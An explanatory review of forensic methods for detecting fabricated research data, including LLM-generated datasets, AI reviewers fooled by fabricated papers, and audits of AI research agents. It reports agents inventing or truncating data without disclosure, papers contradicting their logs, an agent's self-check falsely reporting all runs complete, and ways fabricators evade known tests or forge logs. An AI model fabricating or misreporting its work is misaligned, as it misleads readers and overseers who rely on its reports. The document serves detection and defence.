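The study tests evasion only where the fabricator knows what the checker will do. The team wrote the instructions for avoiding detection after seeing which checks the first files had failed, then used forensic analysis again on the new files. But the study used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models write better programs and follow long instructions more reliably. The four clean files are therefore a better guide than the eight flawed ones to what fabricators can now do against known tests.

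### Relations that nobody specified

Forensic checks of raw data examine how the variables relate to one another. Someone inventing patients has to get those relations right but may not know what they are. The best evidence on this comes from researchers who wanted artificial patient records that could stand in for confidential ones.

Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, asked GPT-4o for 6,166 surgical patients with 13 variables and compared them with real patients at a hospital in Seoul. When the model had only a description of each variable, the synthetic patients weighed 97 kg on average, compared with 62 kg for the real patients, and half had received a blood transfusion, compared with 5% of the real patients. Only two of the 13 variables matched the real data, and one of those was the case number. When the model also received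 summary statistics for the real patients, 12 of the 13 matched.

Barr and colleagues compared the variables one at a time, which cannot show whether the relations between them are right. The variable that failed was body mass index, which GPT-4o had to calculate from each patient's weight and height. The published confidence intervals imply that its standard deviation was about 5.2 among the invented patients and 3.6 among the real ones. If height and weight had the same averages and spreads but were unrelated, the standard deviation would be about 5. Real patients vary less because tall people tend to be heavier. GPT-4o therefore probably chose the heights and weights separately, which a reader can infer without the patient records.

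Newer models still have the problem, though less uniformly. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation Data* (2026), Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues used records of 1,000 Japanese patients with hip fractures. They gave three models the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of nine variables, and the proportions for three others, such as sex. They asked for 1,000 synthetic patients with clinically plausible combinations of values but supplied no correlations.

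Gemini 3.8 Flash reproduced the supplied figures almost exactly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close. GPT-5.6 Sol was further off, and gave patients an average score of 4.9 instead of 15.9 for how well they could look after themselves on admission. None of the three consistently reproduced the correlations, which run from −1 to 1:

| Pair of variables | Real patients | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
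|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of rehabilitation and length of stay | 0.729 | 0.407 | 0.016 | 0.837 |
| Self-care score on admission and at discharge | 0.357 | 0.257 | 0.600 | 0.581 |
| Days until rehabilitation and days until surgery | 0.295 | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.422 |

Some of these errors are much easier to notice than others. Patients who stay longer in hospital receive more rehabilitation, so any clinician would question Claude's correlation of 0.016. A correlation of 0.600 between the two self-care scores looks sensible, and only someone with real data on similar patients would know that it is too high.

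Momosaki and colleagues also tried to predict each patient's score at discharge from the other 11 variables. These variables explained about 26% of the variation in the real data and 63% in Claude's. Claude's invented patients were too predictable, since real patients differ for many reasons that nobody records. Gemini's admission scores had the right mean and standard deviation, but their distribution had a different shape. The middle half of its patients scored between 0 and 26, compared with 0 and 15 in the real data.

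The study is limited as evidence about fraud because each model had a single attempt in an ordinary chat window, without feedback, and nobody asked it to produce data that would withstand a forensic examination. The study also does not show what the models would do for a user who already knew the correlations.

Still, the task grows quickly with the number of variables. Nine variables form 36 pairs, while a file with 91 columns, like one that Carlisle examined, has 4,095. Real data also contain relations that hold only within certain subgroups or change over time. A fabricator who misses some of these relations may still escape detection, because the checker has to know which relation to examine and what it should look like.

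Fabricated data can also fit known relations too exactly. *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, 2026) compared measurements from a real electrical circuit with data from a program that a language model had written. The invented voltages, currents and resistances agreed with Ohm's law to within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, which is only rounding error. The real ones were off by about 0.006 ohms, because separate measurements each have their own error. Kimuya and colleagues conclude that language models cannot produce valid data for unfamiliar experiments, but one circuit is far too little evidence for that. Checking for this flaw is useful, but a fabricator who knows about it can easily correct it.

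### Manipulators who know Benford's law

Customs officers have dealt with fraudsters who know the tests for longer than journals have. Importers who declare false values may know that investigators compare leading digits with Benford's law. In *Robust inference under Benford's law*, Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues (2025) asked how to detect people who make their first digits follow the law but invent the remaining digits.

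Their method relies on the later digits, which also follow a pattern. Under Benford's law, the second digit is between 0 and 4 in 54.7% of numbers, not 50%. This share depends on the first digit, falling from 58.5% for numbers that begin with 1 to 51.3% for numbers that begin with 9. Someone who attaches correct first digits to digits from another source breaks this link, even if the other source also follows Benford's law.

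Barabesi and colleagues simulated such manipulation in lists of 500 values, and set each test to flag 1% of genuine lists. The usual first-digit test caught about 1% of the manipulated lists, no better than flagging lists at random. A new test that combines two measures of the later digits did far better in most cases. When the later digits came from amounts spread evenly over a range, which the researchers treat as typical of human invention, the new test caught about 56%. For other ways of inventing the digits, it caught from 8% to more than 99%.

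Barabesi and colleagues then examined two real traders in data from a customs service in the European Union. The first digits of both fitted Benford's law well, with p-values of about 0.6. The combined test gave a p-value of 0.004 for one trader's 2,298 distinct values, and one of its components gave a p-value below 0.0001 for the other's 290. They do not accuse either trader, since lawful business practices might also affect the digits, and they leave it to the authorities to verify any fraud. The trader with 2,298 values calls for particular caution because it dealt in so few kinds of goods that Benford's law might not apply to it. In that case, the good fit of its first digits needs explaining, rather than the low p-value.

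This helps checkers, but only temporarily, because their method is now public too and cannot detect a list in which all the digits follow Benford's law. Barabesi and colleagues think such a list is hard to produce in practice, since the numbers in a balance sheet or customs declaration must also satisfy legal and administrative constraints. Research data are similarly constrained when the same patients appear in several tables.

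Checkers cannot catch informed fabricators just by trying one new test after another, because each test also flags some genuine data. A new test is useful only after someone has tried it on genuine data from the same field.

### Spotting AI-made tables

A language model may also leave traces that its user does not know about. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) looked for such traces in the results tables of natural language processing papers. They collected 1,012 recent papers by people and had GPT-4o write 976 on similar topics, with results from experiments that never took place.

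TAB-AUDIT uses a separate language model to measure how predictable a table is. It scores the headings and row labels without the numbers, then the digits without the words. In the invented papers, the headings looked conventional, but the digits tended to be unusual for a table of that kind. TAB-AUDIT also uses simpler measures. Invented tables had more repeated values, more sorted columns, smoother trends and fewer decimal places. A standard machine-learning method then combines all the measures into one suspicion score per paper.

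Huang and colleagues measured detection by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random fabricated paper gets a higher suspicion score than a random genuine one. TAB-AUDIT had an AUROC of 0.987 on papers by GPT-4o, the model whose papers it was trained on, and 0.883 on 197 papers by the newer GPT-5.2. Three doctoral students who judged 50 tables by eye had an AUROC of 0.66.

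An AUROC of 0.883 makes TAB-AUDIT seem better for screening than it is, because editors need a cut-off that flags few honest authors. At a cut-off that flagged about 5% of genuine papers, it caught 93% of the GPT-4o papers but only 22% of the GPT-5.2 papers. If 20 of 1,000 submissions contained tables invented by GPT-5.2, the program would flag about four of them, along with about 53 genuine papers.

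Detectors of AI-generated images also lose accuracy when a new generator appears. Huang and colleagues did not ask either model to avoid detection, so a fabricator who did ask might have even more success. They recommend using the program to choose papers for people to examine, and say that its output is not evidence of misconduct.

### Fabricated papers and AI reviewers

A fabricator only has to evade the tests that someone runs. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) studied AI reviewers that simply read a paper and grade it. GPT-5 wrote papers about AI research without doing any experiments, and used various methods to make the results look convincing. Three older OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed them.

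To set acceptance cut-offs, the team had the same reviewers score 200 real submissions to a major AI conference. They chose one cut-off to match the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%. At that cut-off, the reviewers accepted up to 67% of the fabricated papers. At a slightly lower one, they accepted up to 82%.

The most successful papers claimed extraordinary improvements over earlier work. Hartgerink and colleagues had found that unusually large effects were one of the best signs of fabrication, so the reviewers were rewarding a feature that should have raised suspicion. At least one of the three reviewers raised concerns about integrity in 39.5% of these papers, but o3 still gave an acceptable score to a third of the papers it had flagged.

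Asking the reviewers to look for fabrication helped little. On 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, o3 did best when it checked for fabrication while writing a review. It caught 82% of the fabricated papers but also flagged 45% of the real ones. When it only checked for fabrication, it caught 98% of the fabricated papers and flagged 84% of the real ones. The other two models performed close to chance. In another comparison, adding the fabrication check raised the share of papers with warnings from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%.

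These experiments show the danger of treating a favourable AI review as a sign that someone has checked the data. They don't show that fabricated data can pass forensic tests, because the reviewers read only the paper and could not run code. Zubeldia and colleagues showed that newer agents with detailed instructions and tools find far more numerical errors.

### Facts the fabricator does not control

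Checkers often have more than the data to go on, because other people may have records of the events the data describe. Better random numbers would not have hidden the deaths before the official start of Elgazzar's ivermectin trial, or the radioactivity counts for spots that nobody had cut out.

Checking data against public facts is of limited use against a careful fabricator. Weekend operations exposed the invented eye trial, but a fabricator can avoid that mistake by looking at a calendar. Private records are harder to match, because a fabricator does not know which other operations took place in a hospital on a given day, what the pharmacy dispensed, or when a machine was out of service.

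Wjst similarly argued that a committee investigating the eye trial would find no trial registry entry, no written procedures and no backup copy of the data. A fabricator might also use AI to produce some of these documents, but a registry records when an entry arrived, and a hospital keeps its own files. Each additional document must agree with the others too.

But these records protect science only if someone asks for them, and universities and journals often do not. The evasion argument largely holds for readers who have only the published paper and often cannot get the raw data, let alone hospital files, because inventing a consistent set of summary statistics was easy even before AI. For editors who can demand raw data, AI has made fabrication harder to detect, and the four clean files show that a spreadsheet alone is no longer enough. Editors who also ask for original instrument files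 or logs of the analysis make fabrication much harder.

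## Checking how the data were produced

If a suspicious file passes every forensic check, as four of Taloni and colleagues' invented data sets did, a checker has to examine its provenance, the record of how, when and by what instrument or program the data were produced.

### Instrument files, dates and hospital records

Most modern laboratory instruments save a raw file for each measurement, but researchers usually publish a simplified version. In X-ray diffraction, which identifies a crystal from the angles at which it scatters X-rays, the simplified version is two columns of text. Reeves-McLaren explains that the raw file also holds the instrument's settings. A file from a laboratory machine records the voltage and current of the X-ray tube, the type of detector and the time of the scan. A file from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays, also records the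 beam's energy and wavelength, the detector's calibration and the conditions around the sample.

These settings have to agree with one another. An X-ray's wavelength in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) is 12.398 divided by its energy in kiloelectronvolts, so a file that lists an energy of 15 must list a wavelength of 0.827. If a forger entered 1.54, the usual wavelength of a laboratory machine with a copper tube, the two values would not match. A careful forger can get that formula right, but will find it much harder to know which detector a facility used on a given day and when its staff had last calibrated it, because facilities rarely publish these details.

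Reeves-McLaren adds that users cannot routinely edit these settings by hand, but someone with one genuine file could keep its settings and replace the measurements. One of the laboratory formats he mentions, .xrdml, is plain text, and free software can write the format that synchrotrons use. The raw file is therefore most convincing when the facility has kept its own copy. A genuine file shows that the instrument measured something, but not that the sample was the one described in the paper.

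Time stamps show the order and spacing of events. If a scan takes half an hour, one machine cannot have produced two scans five minutes apart. But anyone can set a computer's clock back before saving a file, and in the dispute over Francesca Gino's data, Harvard's expert concluded that someone had changed a file's date by hand. An outside body can supply a date that the researcher does not control. The researcher sends it a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters a single digit. The hash does not reveal the data, but can later prove that the same file existed on that day. It does not prove that the data are real, because a fabricator can send a hash too.

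A trial registry similarly records when researchers submitted their plans, but its staff do not visit the hospital, so anyone can register a trial that never takes place.

Hospital records are stronger evidence because several departments create them for their own purposes. Records from a small clinic are less reliable if the researcher controls all of them. Checking hospital records also cannot reveal fabrication by a researcher who treats real patients and invents only the measurements made for the study, such as pain scores.

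### When an AI agent does the research

An AI agent that does research entirely on a computer can leave a log of every command it ran and every result it obtained, so studies of such agents can test how much a full record helps.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) of Carnegie Mellon University examined two systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, which plan machine learning experiments, run them and write a paper. The task was to sort strings of coloured shapes into two groups according to a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles". To check whether the systems peeked at the test answers, the researchers mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test strings. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would then match only about 80% or 70% of the labels, so a much higher score would be suspicious.

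AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97% to 100% in four of its 20 runs without having peeked. In these runs and a fifth, it had used only part of the supplied data or made up a new data set, and its papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory used part of the data in one of its 20 runs and invented a data set in another, and disclosed neither. The run with the invented data scored 66%, below the ceiling of 70%, so the result did not look wrong. According to the log, the purpose was faster training or prototyping.

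*AI科研智能体违反科研诚信准则* (Jones, 2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* news report, reports that a system also sometimes invented data to replace data that went missing when one part of the system passed work to another. Jeff Clune, who helped develop AI Scientist, told *Science* that its makers do not advocate submitting its output unchanged, and that the system watermarks its papers.

The Carnegie Mellon researchers then asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for four other faults: choosing unsuitable test data, training on the test data, misusing measures of success, and reporting only the best of many attempts. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The table shows the averages across the four faults.

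| Material the model read | Faulty projects flagged | Sound projects flagged | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 47.0% | 44.3% | 51.4% |
| Paper, logs and code | 78.3% | 30.0% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the model did no better than guessing. Jones reports an accuracy of about 80% with the logs. That is close to the share of faults the model caught, but it ignores false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 papers had one of these faults, the audit would flag about 78 of them and 270 sound papers. An editor could use such an audit to decide which logs to read, but not to reject a paper. The test did not measure how well the model detects invented data, because that was not one of the four faults.

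### Papers that do not match the work

Both systems are old by the standards of late 2026, and Luo and colleagues ran AI Scientist v2 with o3-mini as its programmer. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine much newer agents. Ten scientists, most linked to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers. Each agent attempted all 15, with no time limit, and had to submit its code and logs with the finished paper. The agents received the integrity rules in advance, including one requiring every number in the paper to be traceable to a log entry.

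Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. The paper did not match the code in 90 cases, contained numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and described work that the agent had not done in 68. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents failed every time.

A paper failed if it had even one defect, and many defects were small. *Beyond fabrication*, a re-analysis of the same benchmark, lists typical ones, such as a paper that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another that reported ten repeated runs when there had been nine. Only two of the 135 papers presented numbers typed into the code as if the agent had computed them. So although 114 of the papers had integrity defects, it would be inaccurate to say that 114 were fabricated.

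The count also depends on the judge. Lee and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, which also came first among the agents. When *Beyond fabrication* had Claude Opus 5.5 rejudge 30 of the papers, Claude passed 12, twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had. Both judges rated the papers by OpenAI's agents as the cleanest, so bias towards its own company's models probably does not explain GPT-6 Astra's ranking.

In 128 papers, files or records that the instructions required from the agents, such as a dated plan written before the experiments, were missing or inadequate. An agent's own checks can also mislead. Claude Fable 5 planned experiments, left four of them off the list of jobs to run, and then wrote a program that checked the results against that list. The program reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete.

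### Rerunning the code

Reading logs and code shows what an agent ran, and rerunning the code shows whether it gives the printed result. FabScore, a method by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, combines the two. It works in four steps:

1. A coding agent lists every numerical result in the paper, along with the figures, as separate claims.
2. The agent compares each claim with the code and any saved results, which settles some claims immediately.
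3. For the rest, the agent runs the experiments.
4. The agent classes each claim as verified, unverifiable or fabricated.

Chen and colleagues use "fabrication" more broadly than research misconduct rules do. They distinguish data fabrication, where the code uses different data than the paper describes; experiment fabrication, where the code follows a different procedure; and result fabrication, where the reported number differs from what the code produced. None of the three requires intent, so a programming bug can count.

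One paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, which it defined as the share of attempts that reached a goal. The code never measured any attempts and just added random noise to 0.85. Rerunning the script would produce a similar number every time, so the agent has to read the code to find the problem.

Chen and colleagues applied FabScore to 144 papers written mainly by AI, with 6,978 claims. FabScore verified half of the claims, found 28.8% unverifiable and found 21.2% fabricated in the broad sense, mostly because the code ran a different experiment from the one in the paper. At least one fabrication appeared in 16 of the 27 accepted papers from a 2025 conference for AI authors. The conference's AI reviewers had missed more than 85% of the fabrications that FabScore found. FabScore could verify 97.9% of claims in papers from FARS, an automated research system released in 2026.

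When run with Claude Code, FabScore reported 144 fabrications in 30 papers, and human experts confirmed 142 of them, so its accusations in that setup are reliable. With OpenAI's Codex, it reported 337 fabrications in the same papers, and experts confirmed 270. Each agent drew up its own list of claims, so the totals are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that FabScore misses a large share of fabrications when run with Claude Code.

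### Invented numbers and misplaced ones

A number in an AI-written paper can be wrong because nothing produced it, or because it is a real result attached to the wrong experiment. To see which is more common, *Beyond fabrication* traced 211 printed results from 18 of the "Into the Unknown" papers back to the agents' files. It found proper support for 158. Of the other 53 results, 47 were real numbers from the wrong source, and only six appeared nowhere in the files. Those six may not be invented, since an agent can calculate a value without saving it.

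The misplaced numbers came from many kinds of source. One paper gave a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method, but that was the score of the older method that the new one was meant to beat. Another printed a standard deviation as an error rate. A third reported that its method multiplied the number of operations by 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was the time in seconds that one step took.

A person who knowingly credits a new method with another method's score is falsifying results. When an agent reports the wrong method's score, a reviewer cannot tell from the files whether it did something comparable or just copied the wrong line, but the damage to a reader who relies on the result is the same either way.

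Searching the files for the printed number doesn't catch misplaced numbers, because they do appear in the files. This check accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. The researchers therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. The program then repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers, such as 0.4573 and 0.4593 instead of 0.4583, and accepts the original only if the words and labels match better for it than for any of the ten.

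The program accepted 85 numbers, of which 78 were correct. But it accepted only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest also had proper support. Failing to trace a number is therefore a reason to look further, not evidence that the number is false.

### Recomputing every printed number

A checker can avoid the search if whoever writes a number also states how to calculate it. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PAPERANCHOR*, built a tool that requires this of AI agents. For each number, the agent writes a "recipe", a few lines of code that calculate the unrounded value from the raw data. The tool reruns the recipe whenever the agent edits the paper. A number *v*, printed to *d* decimals, passes if

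|recipe's result − *v*| ≤ 0.5 × 10⁻ᵈ

Suppose the agent types an accuracy of 84.8%, but its recipe gives 81.8421%. The difference of almost 3 percentage points exceeds the limit of 0.05, so the number fails the check and the agent receives the calculated value. GRIM makes the same allowance for rounding, but it tests whether any data could produce a number, while PaperAnchor checks the number against the actual data.

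Two further rules make cheating harder. The recipe must read data files that existed before the agent began writing and have not changed since, so the agent cannot create a file to support a number. The recipe also may not contain the printed number.

Nguyen and Bagci tried the method on 300 numbers that agents had added or changed while revising papers. Two AI auditors agreed that 13 were wrong. Recomputing caught 12 of them, while a program that looked up stored values caught one. Recomputing also flagged 24 of 193 correct numbers, so a person still has to check each flagged number. It can miss an error when the recipe calculates something slightly different from what the sentence describes. For example, one paper referred to 14 data series when there were only 12, because the recipe counted two variants as separate series.

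The check worked best when it ran automatically after every edit. In papers with up to six planted errors, the automatic check left none. Agents that could choose whether to run the check left an average of 2.96 errors, and agents without it left 3.08. The test was easy, because the planted errors were all in numbers that already had correct recipes.

Recomputing cannot show that the raw data are genuine, since averages calculated correctly from invented patients will also pass.

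Logs can also be forged. Luo and colleagues forged some to create test cases, changing a system's code so that it trained on the test data and then altering the logs to match. A genuine log can also mislead if someone runs an agent twenty times and submits only the log of the one run that worked. A copy held by the company that runs the model would be harder to alter, and the company's list of sessions could reveal the other nineteen runs.

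### Privacy, cost and missing records

Privacy is the most common reason for withholding hospital files, and journals should not collect these files. An auditor bound by confidentiality can instead visit the hospital and check a random sample of the trial's patients against its records. If a tenth of the patients in a large trial are invented, a sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The auditor needs to report only how many patients matched.

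The time a check takes depends on how much of the work the checker repeats. The agents in *Into the Unknown* took 1,943 hours to produce their papers, and the judge took 63 hours to assess them, or about 28 minutes per paper. Repeating the experiments would have taken far longer, and a checker cannot rerun a clinical trial. Large files also make checking harder. The tracing program in *Beyond fabrication* finished on only 102 of the 135 papers, mainly because the other papers' files were too large or took too long to search.

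Records for older work may no longer exist. Laboratories replace their computers, notebooks get lost, and few researchers kept instrument files that journals did not ask for. Honest researchers lose files too, so a missing file is weak evidence of fraud. A reviewer may still reasonably give less weight to a result that nobody can check.

Asking for records at submission avoids this problem, but some laboratories cannot supply them. An old instrument may export only text, and a small hospital may keep its records on paper. Depositing files need not be expensive, since repositories such as Zenodo and Figshare already accept them. Reeves-McLaren recommends a folder for each paper, with a subfolder for each figure. Skilled staff cost more, and he notes that the people who calibrate instruments and manage data are often the first to lose their jobs when budgets shrink. Where no raw file exists,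 journals could accept a photograph of a notebook page, although AI can fake photographs too.
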